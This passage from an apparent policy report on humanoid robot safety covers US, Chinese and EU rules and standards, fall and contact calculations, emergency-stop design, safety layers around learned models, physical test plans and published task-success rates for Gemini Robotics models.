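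The listing could also make some safety work harder. Changes to foreign robots authorised before the listing now depend on a waiver, which lasts until at least 1 January 2029 and covers software updates that reduce harm to consumers, but not hardware changes. A maker that discovered a joint traps children's fingers could probably send out a patch to limit the joint's movement, but might need separate permission to redesign the joint. If regulators adopt a proposal that K&L Gates describes, the number of foreign robots a company may import for research and development would also fall from 4,000 to 40. Forty robots are plenty for laboratory tests such as dropping loads and pushing robots over, but perhaps too few for a long trial across many homes.

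### The trouble with defining a robot by its shape

Some bills in Congress are narrower than the FCC listing and target humanoids by describing their bodies. *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, by Alden and Michael of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, examines two of these bills, both on national security.

The Humanoid ROBOT Act, which Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced in November 2025, covers robots with a head, torso, arms and legs, "or any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". Courts would have to decide whether this includes a robot with two arms and a torso on a wheeled base, a design that has become popular over the past year and that AgiBot and Unitree both make. The GUARD Act of 2026 is clearer but leaves more out, because it covers only robots that move on two or four jointed limbs. It would not cover a wheeled robot with the same cameras, arms and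 network connection, or a robot with six legs.

Alden and Michael would define robots by their autonomy instead of their shape. That makes sense for bills about spying, because a wheeled robot's camera records as much as a legged robot's. But autonomy is hard to measure too. They point out that the international standard for robot vocabulary gives little guidance on it, which is partly why legislators use shape instead.

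A product safety assessor has to consider anatomy, because a 70 kg robot on legs can fall on someone however little autonomy it has. The FCC's definition is based mostly on what a machine can do, which avoids disputes over body shape but puts a humanoid in the same class as a robot vacuum. The IEEE study group's approach separately scores movement, contact with people and behaviour in an emergency stop, and looks more useful than relying on either body shape or capability.

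Even proposals meant to avoid the problem can have it. Ingold recommends four tiers of regulation based on physical capability and autonomy, and puts "humanoid robots in care settings" in the highest. A wheeled robot that lifts a frail patient out of bed would seem to belong one tier down, with ordinary home robots, though the patient would be in just as much danger if it let go. It would be better to define the top tier by the robot's strength and weight and the people nearby, without the word "humanoid".

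### Agility Robotics' case for voluntary standards

Agility Robotics wants the federal government to put voluntary standards ahead of "prescriptive regulation". It suggests issuing guidance on workplace safety, developing frameworks for people and robots working together, and working with the government's standards institute to measure what humanoids can do. It cites its Digit robot's laboratory approval, and the more than 100,000 containers the robot has moved for customers, as evidence that the industry is ready.

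There is a reasonable argument for this position, although Agility does not spell it out. Engineers have not settled how a balancing robot should stop safely, and a binding rule written now could lock in a poor method. A voluntary standard is easier to revise, and a warehouse customer can still make it binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

The argument is much weaker for homes. Few families would know which standard to ask for, and a maker that ignored a voluntary standard could sell its robot more cheaply. Agility's evidence comes from logistics sites, where the employer controls who enters. An assessor would also need an injury count alongside the container count to learn much about safety.

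Agility has a financial interest in lighter safety rules because they would lower its costs. Yet in the same paper it asks the government to intervene heavily in the humanoid market, with tariffs and anti-dumping measures against foreign competitors, tax incentives for businesses that buy robots, and government purchasing. Its view of standards may still be right, but a regulator should look for support from people who don't sell robots. Agility also acknowledges that it has to buy some components abroad, so the FCC's 65% test could cause it trouble as well.

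### China's standards so far

Chinese national standards are either recommended or mandatory. Companies can choose whether to follow a recommended standard, but Chinese law bars the sale or import of products that fail a mandatory one. The national standards published so far for humanoids are recommended ones.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) formed a committee in late 2025 to work on standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, which is AI that acts through a physical body, according to ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026). A national standard system for the field followed in February 2026. It sets out which standards the industry needs and how they fit together, so it does not in itself limit what a robot may do.

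In August, MIIT consulted on a draft guideline for building such a system for the humanoid industry, with at least 100 key standards by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that these would cover testing, components, uses, safety governance and methods for grading robots' capabilities. The draft describes humanoids as AI-driven devices with "human-like forms and capabilities" that can perform complex tasks autonomously. It doesn't define human-like form or autonomy precisely, so a wheeled robot with two arms could again be a borderline case. This imprecision does little harm in a planning document, but a mandatory standard would need a stricter definition.

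Sina's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reports that China's market regulator approved the first six national standards for humanoids in October. They take effect on 1 April 2027, and RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) identifies them as recommended standards. Five set technical requirements for a general framework, perception, decision-making, movement and handling objects. The sixth covers a simulation platform where different companies' robots run through the same scenes under the same rules.

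Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) gives some of the figures:

| What the standards measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Walking speed near people | Advised maximum of 0.5 metres a second |
| Top stable walking speed on level ground, carrying nothing | At least 1 metre a second |
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85% success |
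| Extracting and combining information to make decisions | At least 95% accuracy |
| Updating the robot's sense of its own joints and posture | At least 200 times a second |

Most of these figures describe competence. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the organisation that led the drafting on movement, calls them a floor, not a ceiling. They should help buyers compare robots whose makers previously measured success in different ways, but they are loose as safety limits. A warehouse robot handling 100 boxes an hour could fail ten grasps an hour and still meet the 90% figure, which doesn't distinguish a box left on the shelf from one dropped on someone's foot.

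The speed limit near people, 0.5 metres a second, is more directly about safety. Chen and colleagues' Unitree G1 carried out 1.6 seconds of commands at a time. In that time, a robot walking at the limit would cover 0.8 metres, compared with about 2.2 metres at the walking speed 1X lists for NEO. Beijing Daily calls the limit a red line, but it is an advised maximum in a recommended standard. It also applies only to walking, so a robot could comply with it while swinging an arm quickly or falling over.

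Another Chinese standard covers the robot's whole life, from production to recycling. 周 (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, reports that it gives each humanoid a permanent 29-character identity code. Makers must register robots sold or used in China, and anyone who replaces a key part must link the code again and retest the robot. By June, an online platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models. Officials were still signing up cities and companies to apply the standard, so its wording may be stricter than current practice.

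Retesting after a repair is a good rule that European or American regulators could copy. For humanoids, the rule should also apply when the maker replaces the action model, because that can change the robot's behaviour more than a new motor would.

### What the December notice proposes

On 2 December 2026, MIIT invited comments on nine mandatory national standards for humanoids. Some English-language coverage gives the impression that drafts of the standards already exist. For example, the summary attached to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) refers to an "ethics draft", although the article itself describes the standards as planned.

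MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) concerns proposed projects to write or revise standards. The comment form is for feedback on whether to set up each project, and the comment period runs for a week, from 3 to 9 December. If the ministry approves the projects, the next steps are drafting and, normally, a consultation on the text. Makers and assessors therefore cannot yet use these standards to design or test robots.

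One project covers ethical design. Stan lists the subjects of the other eight as electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other), cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine. The state news agency has described what the ethics standard is intended to cover. The table below lists duties from *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), and its last column gives possible ways for an assessor to check them.

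| Subject | Proposed duty | How an assessor might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Keep reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is on | See whether children and people with poor sight or hearing notice the reminder |
| Emotional dependence | Limit excessive emotional companionship and never encourage dependence; provide a one-touch switch for the emotional mode; get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact | Test the switch and the confirmation directly; study households over months to detect dependence |
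| Data | Get informed consent, protect private situations automatically, encrypt biometric data, delete data on time and destroy it irreversibly when the robot is scrapped | Inspect the robot's storage, and get the cloud supplier's help to check for copies |
| Traceability | Carry a unique code that no one can alter | Try to change the code, and check that it survives repairs |

The emotional duties address products already on sale. In June, the Chinese company UBTech launched a line of lifelike companion robots, and China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports more than 13,361 pre-orders, over ten times the company's sales of full-size humanoids in 2025. UBTech advertises a model that recognises more than 20 emotions. In the EU, emotion recognition would probably make such a robot a high-risk AI system. The Chinese plan would allow emotional features and let the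 user turn them off. That respects the choice of a lonely adult who wants a companion, but someone who already depends on the robot may be the least likely to turn them off.

Some of these duties could conflict with physical safety, which the drafters will have to address. A robot that protects privacy by switching off its cameras in a bathroom can't see a person lying on the floor, so it would have to stop moving or leave before switching them off. A care robot has no time to ask permission before steadying a falling grandparent, which would be a problem if the rules treat that as intimate contact. Deleting recordings quickly could also destroy evidence of an accident, unless the separate standard on data recording makes an exception.

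The ethics plan deals mainly with what the robot says and records, so it fits the reasoning model better than the action model. The danger of a box coming down on a hand would fall under the mechanical safety standard, if that standard covers learned movements at all. A traditional mechanical standard might address sharp edges, trapped fingers and stopping distances without considering how a model chooses where to put the box.

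The science ministry's ethics guidelines for robot research, issued on 30 November, come slightly closer to addressing physical control. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they call for manual takeover mechanisms that let a person suspend, adjust or end what a robot is doing. They also ask developers to avoid emotional manipulation of children, older people and people with disabilities. Manual takeover is most useful when a robot is slowly doing the wrong task.

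### How the two countries compare with the EU

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | Sale of a connected mobile robot, with its place of production deciding whether it can get an authorisation; use at work; a dangerous consumer product | Being a humanoid, for the standards written specifically for them | Being machinery or radio equipment; stricter AI rules if a high-risk system is inside |
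| Evidence before sale | An FCC authorisation, including a declaration that the robot is not on the Covered List; no general test of behaviour | No behaviour test under the six recommended standards unless the maker chooses to follow them; the planned mandatory standards have no text yet | A risk assessment and technical documents showing that the robot meets the safety requirements |
| Who checks | The FCC's authorisation system before sale; the Department of War for exemptions; OSHA and the CPSC mostly after a problem appears | Not settled for the planned mandatory standards | The maker, or a notified body if a self-evolving system performs a safety function |
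| What is left out | Falls, crushed hands and bad judgement, before sale | Limits, test methods and start dates for the mandatory standards | A definition of "self-evolving", and the high-risk AI requirements for machinery until as late as August 2028 |

Only the EU, of the three, already has a law that requires the maker of the invented robot to assess its physical hazards before selling it, though the maker may be able to approve its own assessment. China's requirements could go further than the EU's if its mechanical safety standard turns out to include tests of learned behaviour. In the United States, the maker could lawfully sell the home version after an authorisation that covers its radio and supply chain. A family there would learn how the robot behaves around a two-year-old only if the maker had tested this for another market, or for its own reasons, and chose to publish the results.

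## Testing the body: falls, stops and contact with people

Before testing anything else about the robot's body, an assessor has to know whether people can stop it safely. On most machines, an emergency stop cuts power to the motors. A robot arm bolted to the floor then brakes and stays where it is, but a two-legged humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts its power, its legs give way and it may fall on the person who pressed the button.

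### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Engineers call an immediate power cut a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power until the machine has stopped. Agility Robotics gave its Digit humanoid a category 1 stop so that it could halt gently without falling over, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a separate safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new danger because Digit would fall if it lost contact with the controller. They later put a dedicated safety computer on board, which can intervene when the main software makes a bad decision. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and kept every Digit it deployed behind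 barriers.

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is the first version meant to work alongside people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it can stop or sit down when people come close, but that legged humanoids are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels. Sitting makes sense in a warehouse because a seated robot can't fall far, but in a home the robot might sit on a toddler standing behind it.

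A category 1 stop also depends on the battery, motors and balance controller working. If a knee joint breaks or the controller crashes, the robot can't lower itself gently. The maker has to show how reliably the stop works and how the robot falls when a controlled stop is impossible.

### How hard a falling robot lands

A simple calculation gives the scale of the danger. Treat the invented robot as a uniform rod, 1.7 m long and weighing 70 kg, that tips over from upright with its foot fixed in place. Its centre of mass drops by half its length, which releases this much energy:

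energy = mass × gravity × half the length = 70 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 580 joules

All of this energy goes into rotation. A rod turning about one end has a moment of inertia of one-third of its mass times its length squared. Setting the rotational energy equal to the energy released gives the speed of the head as it lands:

speed = √(3 × gravity × length) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 metres a second

That is about 25 km/h, compared with about 21 km/h for an object dropped from the same height. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the rod takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor. An alert adult might get out of the way, but someone kneeling at a shelf with their back to the robot probably would not.

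Mass cancels out of the formula for speed, so a 30 kg robot of the same height would land just as fast, though with about 250 joules of energy instead of 580. Only making the robot shorter would reduce its landing speed. The invented robot is fairly typical. The humanoids in Prather and Keller's survey averaged 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight, and robots from all but two makers had hard outer surfaces of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

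A real robot can use its knees and arms to soften a fall. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a learned controller that takes over when a fall begins. In most cases it pulls in the legs to lower the pelvis, so that the lower body lands first. Across more than 5,000 simulated falls, it cut the peak contact force by 68.3% compared with a controller that kept trying to walk. But the researchers aimed to protect the robot, and measured forces between the robot and the ground. The controller sometimes swings out an arm to shield the head and hands, and that arm could hit a bystander.

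Padding can also reduce the force of an impact. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre, a 12 mm layer cut the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. They also fitted the material to a 42 kg humanoid, which survived drops from 3 m and tumbles down long staircases. Some of the researchers work for the robot maker EngineAI, but the force measurements are specific enough for another laboratory to repeat. The measurements are good evidence that the robot and the floor will survive a fall, but they don't show whether a child underneath would. Testing that requires dropping the padded robot on a child-sized dummy with force sensors inside.

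### What the limits on contact measure

The best-known limits on contact between robots and people come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It describes four ways for people and robots to share a space, which *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists as monitored stops, hand guiding, safe distances, and limits on power and force. Only the last allows a robot moving on its own to touch someone, and the contact limits apply to that method.

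These limits are based on pain and give little direct information about injury. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them mainly to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. The study did not test brief impacts. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force, based on other evidence that tissue tolerates short loads better.

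To turn a force limit into a limit on the robot's movement, the specification treats the body as a spring. The energy stored in a spring is its force squared, divided by twice its stiffness. For an adult's chest, ISO/TS 15066 allows 280 newtons in a brief impact and assumes a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre:

energy = 280² ÷ (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules

The falling robot releases about 370 times as much. Not all of that would go into the person, but even a tenth would be about 37 times the limit. Under the same model, the robot's head could touch a standing adult's chest at no more than about 0.46 metres a second, and in a full fall it reaches 7.1. This calculation treats the head as an object of about 23 kg, because the end of a pivoting rod hits like an object with a third of the rod's mass. It also uses the specification's figure of 40 kg for the part of the adult's body that moves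 with the chest.

Exceeding a pain limit does not always cause injury, so an arm that presses slightly too hard may only leave a bruise. A robot that falls on someone exceeds the limits by so much that the gap between pain and injury is not reassuring. The limits are also based on healthy adults, so they are reasonable for warehouse staff but a poor guide for a two-year-old or a frail grandparent.

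Data on actual injuries would be more useful, but little exists. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026), which used pig tissue to study injuries to hands and fingers, notes that most existing figures come from clinical experience or severe car crashes. The paper considers crash data less relevant to robots because they mainly concern the head, chest and neck, while robots are more likely to hurt hands and fingers. That is fair for a robot arm on a bench, but a humanoid can fall on someone's head, so its assessor should take the crash data seriously.

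### Which standards exist in late 2026

ISO has not yet published a safety standard specifically for walking humanoids. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), dated 21 September, reports that a guide prepared for the French publication Robot Magazine looked at five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, and that none had been published. In early October, Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026) still described the rules for humanoids without fences as nowhere near ready.

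| Standard | What it covers | Status | Use for the invented robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots, and the applications and work cells built around them | Current edition published in February 2025 | The warehouse version's arms and workstation |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Ways for people and industrial robots to share a space, with limits on contact | Published in 2016; ISO 10218-2 now contains the same contact limits | Contact between the arms and adult workers |
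| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition still current; revision awaiting final approval in September | The home version |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft, with no publication date announced | The warehouse version, once it is published |

Zanella and colleagues explain that, under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, engineers can no longer call a robot "collaborative" in itself. They can design and validate only a particular application as collaborative, meaning the robot together with its task and surroundings. The maker of a general-purpose robot therefore cannot test its arms once and declare them safe for whatever the owner asks. ISO 10218-1 also does not cover lifting or carrying people, or use in places open to the public or to people of all ages, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025).

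ISO 25785-1 is the standard that most closely fits humanoids. ISO says it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a humanoid in a shop would probably fall outside it. A separate second part, on fitting these robots into a particular workplace, is planned. In January 2026 the European standards bodies began a project to adopt the first part, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1* from DIN, the German standards institute.

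Agility proposed this standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, and helps lead the work on it. Makers often write standards because they know the machines best. They also benefit from requirements that their own products can meet, so an assessor should check that the final text requires severe enough fall tests.

The home version will depend on the revised ISO 13482, which ISO describes as setting requirements for physical contact and adding information on the reliability of safety functions. The description does not mention balance. Unless the full text covers falls, the version that works among trained adults will have a dedicated standard for falling, but the home version will not, even though it could land on a toddler.

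### What an assessor can use in the meantime

Without a matching harmonised standard, a maker in the EU has to use evidence to make its safety case on falls. Existing standards can support parts of that case. ISO 12100 gives a general method for risk assessment, ISO 10218 covers how the arms and workstation should behave, and ISO 13849 covers the reliability of safety controls. ISO 13855 covers the use of laser scanners and light curtains to detect people, as *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) explains. For a humanoid, an assessor can then list the hazards that none of these standards covers, most of which will concern balance, and ask for a direct test of each.

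The rules on distance show why existing methods need adapting. Suppose a robot takes 0.3 seconds to detect someone and another 1.5 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 2.7 metres, and a robot walking at 0.5 metres a second could cover 0.9 metres. If the stop fails and the robot topples forward, its head reaches another 1.7 metres. The total is 5.3 metres, compared with 3.6 metres for a robot that cannot fall over. A humanoid that stopped whenever anyone came within 5.3 metres could do little work in a busy aisle and almost none in a kitchen.

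The maker could reduce the safe distance by making the robot stop faster or lower its body as people approach. Either design is reasonable if the maker measures the stopping time with the heaviest load and on the worst permitted floor. A stopping time measured with an empty-handed robot on dry concrete would make the safe distance too short.

### How engineers grade a safety function

A protective stop is one the machine triggers itself, for example when a scanner detects someone too close. Engineers grade such functions by how often they would fail dangerously, meaning they would not work if needed. ISO 13849 has five performance levels, from a to e. At level a, the average rate can be as high as one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. Level d requires a rate below one in a million hours, and level e below one in ten million.

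Digit's safety controller supports functions at level d, according to Automation World. If 1,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, the fleet would run for 2 million hours annually. Over that time, a stop function that only just met level d would fail dangerously about twice. Such a failure would injure someone only if a person was in the way at the time.

Engineers mostly calculate these rates instead of waiting for failures. They start with how long each component lasts, then consider whether a second channel can take over when the first fails, how many faults the system detects by itself, and whether one event could disable both channels. The level applies to the whole chain, from the sensor through the controller to the motors, so a level d controller does not give the robot a level d stop if the stop also depends on an unrated balance controller.

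This method works for parts that wear out or break, but it does not rate the mistakes of a neural network, which can miss a person while every component works perfectly. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes functional safety, the tradition behind these grades, as preventing harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. Missing a person is not a hardware failure or, in the usual sense, a programming error. It may result from dim light or a posture that was rare in the training data, and it will probably happen again in the same conditions. Adding a second computer with the same network would not help, because both would make the same mistake.

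Suppose a detection model misses one person in every 10,000 who approach, and 20 people approach the robot each hour. It would miss someone every 500 hours on average, which is 2,000 times the highest failure rate level d allows. The computer running the model could still meet level d, so a brochure could truthfully list that level.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes how Gemini Robotics 1.5, the previous generation of the company's robot models, can detect people entering the work area and stop. It calls this part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A certified laser scanner does a much simpler job. It measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, within a stated response time, and the machine stops if the scanner detects a fault in itself.

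The scanner is too simple to distinguish a person from a pallet, so it causes unnecessary stops. It also usually covers only one flat slice of space. If that slice is at shin height, the scanner will detect someone kneeling in front of the robot but may miss an arm reaching over a low shelf. A camera with a good model could detect both, which is why makers want to use learned detection for safety.

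Agility is trying to get such a system certified. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer Digit uses to detect people, says the two companies will check the software and AI components against ISO 13849 and two other documents before a third party makes the final decision. One of those two documents, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is a technical report that gives guidance on AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. Agility is also contributing to another specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and wants it to cover measured AI performance and monitoring after deployment. Performance data and monitoring would address the failure to detect a person more directly than a performance level does. An assessor offered a certificate for learned detection should ask how often the model missed people in tests, and which people it missed.

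### Putting a simple layer around the learned one

Makers usually avoid certifying the learned models by placing a simpler safety controller between them and the motors. When the action model proposes a movement, the controller checks the robot's speed, force, position and distance from anyone nearby against fixed limits. If the movement would break a limit, the controller slows or stops the robot. Feng and colleagues recommend safeguards of this kind to block unsafe commands while the robot is working.

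Because the layer enforces the limits, the assessor does not have to understand the action model. A new version of the model could choose worse movements, but it could not move an arm faster than the layer permits. The maker can therefore update the model without certifying the limits again, as long as the update cannot alter them.

This arrangement is weaker for a balancing robot, because the safety layer cannot cut the power without risking a fall. A controlled stop depends on the balance controller, which may itself be a learned model. The maker can have the safety layer check the robot's tilt and lower the robot while it still has some margin of balance. This will not prevent every fall, and the assessor still needs evidence about the controller.

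Other dangers occur with every limit respected:

- **Hot liquid.** A sudden protective stop could itself spill tea on a child.
- **Sharp tools.** Twenty newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water, is harmless when spread over a palm. Through a knife point of one square millimetre, it produces about a thousand times the pressure it would over ten square centimetres. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* notes that risk assessments for sharp and pointed contacts are still missing.
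- **A trapped hand.** If the robot has lowered a box onto someone's fingers, stopping leaves the box there. A 15 kg box presses down with about 147 newtons, already more than the 140 that ISO/TS 15066 allows for sustained force on a hand. The robot needs to lift the box again, or at least let someone push it away easily.
- **A person who needs help.** Lifting a 60 kg adult takes about 590 newtons, roughly four times the sustained force that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the chest. A robot that always stops when people come close cannot steady someone who is falling, and one that stops halfway through a lift could drop them.

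The layer could handle some of these with different limits for different tasks, such as a lower speed when the robot holds a knife. But a learned model would probably have to recognise the knife. A cruder solution is often better, such as fitting a gripper that cannot hold a knife or supplying a closed cup that the gripper can hold. No setting of a general-purpose safety layer seems adequate for lifting people, so a maker should treat lifting as a separate application with its own design and tests.

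### The physical tests to demand

Falls deserve the most attention because they can do the most damage, but they are not the only danger. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into 12 types. Falls onto a person were the most common, with 18 events (14.3%). Strikes by an arm or the torso accounted for 15, movements caused by perception errors for 13, and crushing or pinching during a handover for 12. Another six happened when a robot stopped or restarted. Calculating an injury rate would also require the number of hours the robots worked, but these figures can help regulators check whether a test plan is too narrow.

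The first four tests below cover falls caused by a push, a loss of power, a slip and a trip, the same causes that Wang and colleagues simulated. The maker should state the pass marks before testing begins, and a separate calculation has to determine how many times to run each test.

| Test | How to run it | What failing looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of power | Cut the power while the robot stands, walks, turns and carries its heaviest load, with dummies at the edge of the declared danger zone | Any part of the robot or its load lands outside the zone |
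| Controlled stop | Trigger it at top speed, in mid-step and with an uneven load | The robot falls, drops the load, or takes longer or travels further than declared |
| Push | Push from every side, with and without a load | It falls at a force the maker said it could withstand, or steps into a person's space to recover |
| Slip and trip | Use wet floors, cables, rugs and small toys | It falls where the conditions of use permit walking, or throws what it is carrying |
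| Lost connection | Cut the cloud link and the link to the stop button separately, during a lift | It falls, freezes in a dangerous pose, or carries on with no working stop |
| Approaching person | Move adult and child dummies towards it, including kneeling, seated and partly hidden ones | It makes contact before stopping, or misses some kinds of people more than others |
| Contact | Measure force and pressure at the hands, elbows, knees and any held object | Any reading exceeds the limit for that part of the body |
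| Trapping | Put a dummy hand under a box, in a joint and in the gripper | Pressure continues after the stop, or one person cannot free the hand without power |
| Restart | Restore power and press reset with a dummy within reach | The robot moves before someone has checked that the area is clear |
| Wear | Repeat the stops and contact tests after long use and after a fall | Stopping gets slower, or damage goes undetected |

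Regulators could easily leave out the wear test. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, unpadded joints failed after around 20 drops from one metre because their structures bent or their gears jammed. A robot that gets up after a fall and returns to work may have a damaged knee, so it may not stop as it did in testing. A sensible rule would keep it out of service after any hard fall until someone has inspected it.

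A polished video cannot replace these results. Koetsier points out that demonstrations show what a robot can do under ideal conditions and leave out the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe. The assessor should choose when to cut the power each time, without warning the maker, because a robot is much easier to catch when it is standing still than when it is mid-step and carrying a box.

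The warehouse version could plausibly pass. If it always falls within two metres, the operator can mark a lane, keep people out of it, and teach staff where not to kneel. The home version would almost certainly fail any version of the power test with a child-sized dummy beside it. Better software could make falls rarer, but a broken joint or dead battery could still make a 70 kg robot fall from standing height. The maker would have to sell a much lighter and shorter robot, put it on a base that stays upright without power, or keep it away from small children.

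## Testing the learned model: task success and judgement of danger

A robot that stops and falls safely can still put a box down on someone's hand, because learned models determine where the box goes. Assessors of those models have to test whether the robot completes its tasks, recognises danger, and acts on the danger it recognises. A good result on one test can hide a bad result on another. Suppose someone is kneeling beside the shelf. The action model may place boxes accurately almost every time, and the reasoning model may correctly answer, from a photograph of the scene, that the box could crush the person's hand. The robot may still lower the box if the warning reaches the action model too late or not at all.

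### Ways to test a learned model

The most direct method is to give a real robot the same task many times and count how often it succeeds. Real trials include worn joints, bad light and slow networks, but they take a long time because someone has to reset the room after each attempt, and they can't safely include a real toddler.

In simulation, engineers run the same models in a virtual room where a program calculates the physics. They can repeat a rare event, such as a child running out from behind a sofa, thousands of times overnight. The results are only as reliable as the simulated physics, and it is hard to model how a cloth folds or a wet cup slips.

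A newer method tests the action model in generated video. The tester gives the action model a starting picture, and it outputs a movement. A video model then generates what the robot's cameras would show after that movement. The action model responds to the new images, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The tester can add a child or a pair of scissors to the starting picture without putting anyone at risk.

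In December 2025, Google's robotics researchers compared this method's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics action model, across five tasks on a two-armed robot. The generated videos could predict which versions would do better, including in unfamiliar scenes, and could expose unsafe behaviour. An assessor could therefore use the method to look for problems and choose which situations to try on a real robot. Its predictions are weaker evidence for a safety case, because a test can rank eight models correctly and still get their failure rates wrong. The trials also did not include a walking robot.

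Question sets are the cheapest method and need no robot. The tester gives the reasoning model a description, picture or video and asks what is dangerous about it. This measures only the model's answers, which may not match what the robot does.

Results can differ a lot between test methods. Google DeepMind scored how well its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, directed the action model or person controlling the robot. The reasoning model scored 42.9% with a simulated action model, 60.0% with an action model on a real robot, and 74.0% with a person operating the robot remotely on its instructions. Simulation gave the lowest score here but might give the highest on another robot. The person probably made up for vague instructions and corrected bad grasps, so an assessor can learn little from a remotely operated demonstration about how the robot would manage alone.

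### How often humanoids complete their tasks

Google DeepMind has published success rates by task for Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2, and Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* also lists them. The last column below gives examples of failures that could hurt someone, but Google did not measure how often they happened.

| Task | Success rate | A failure that could hurt someone |
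|---|---|---|
| Pick something up from a shelf | 76.3% | The object falls on a person below |
| Pick something up from a table | 68.4% | A glass or hot drink goes over the edge |
| Pick something up from the floor | 45.7% | The robot loses its balance, or its hand hits a crawling child |
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% | The bulb breaks |
| Tie a trash bag | 44% | Sharp rubbish spills out |
| Seal a ziplock bag | 40% | Probably none |
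| Screw in a light bulb | 36% | A loose bulb falls later |
| Use a dustpan | 32% | Broken glass stays on the floor |

The five tasks that need finger dexterity average about 49% success, but that average describes none of them well. Unscrewing a bulb leaves room for error, while screwing one in requires the robot to keep it aligned while turning it. A regulator should therefore ask for results by task rather than accept an average. All three pick-up rates are below the 90% that China's recommended standards set for grasping rigid objects with one arm, although the tests probably differ.

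A robot is less likely to complete a longer job because each step can fail. If a job has five steps and each succeeds 76.3% of the time, independently of the others, the robot completes the whole job about 26% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes can do better by trying again. According to Google DeepMind, ER 2 was right 82.4% of the time when judging from video whether a task had succeeded, so it was wrong about once in every six judgements. If it judges a badly placed box to be correctly placed, the robot leaves the box hanging over the edge of the shelf.

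These rates are already somewhat out of date. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor that Google describes as its most capable action model, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. Newer robots will probably do better than the table suggests, but an assessor needs results for the version the maker has installed. Humanoid Guide also notes that Google's July release included no independent test results.

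The amount of training on a task affects a robot's success as much as the model's age does. On the two robot bodies that were new to On-Device 2, Google DeepMind recorded success rates of 6.7% and 24.4% with the least training data per task, and 53.3% and 75.6% with the most. A maker could report very good results by choosing the tasks its robot had been trained on most, so an assessor should ask how much training the model had on each tested task.

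Task success is also an incomplete measure of usefulness, because people leave a lot unsaid. Someone who asks a robot to put tea beside their grandmother wants the cup within her reach but away from the edge of the table. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), an overview of robots run by reasoning models, found no test that measures whether real robots do what real users meant over repeated sessions. It cites research in which difficulty working out unstated intentions significantly limited the performance of every family of models tested.

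Task success does not measure safety, because a robot can fail a task harmlessly or hurt someone while completing it. A tester who checks only whether a towel was folded would count a trial as a success even if the robot knocked over a toddler first. The maker should record what happened in every trial, such as whether the robot dropped something, touched someone or gave up, and report injuries and near misses separately from task success.

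### Turning injury records into a test

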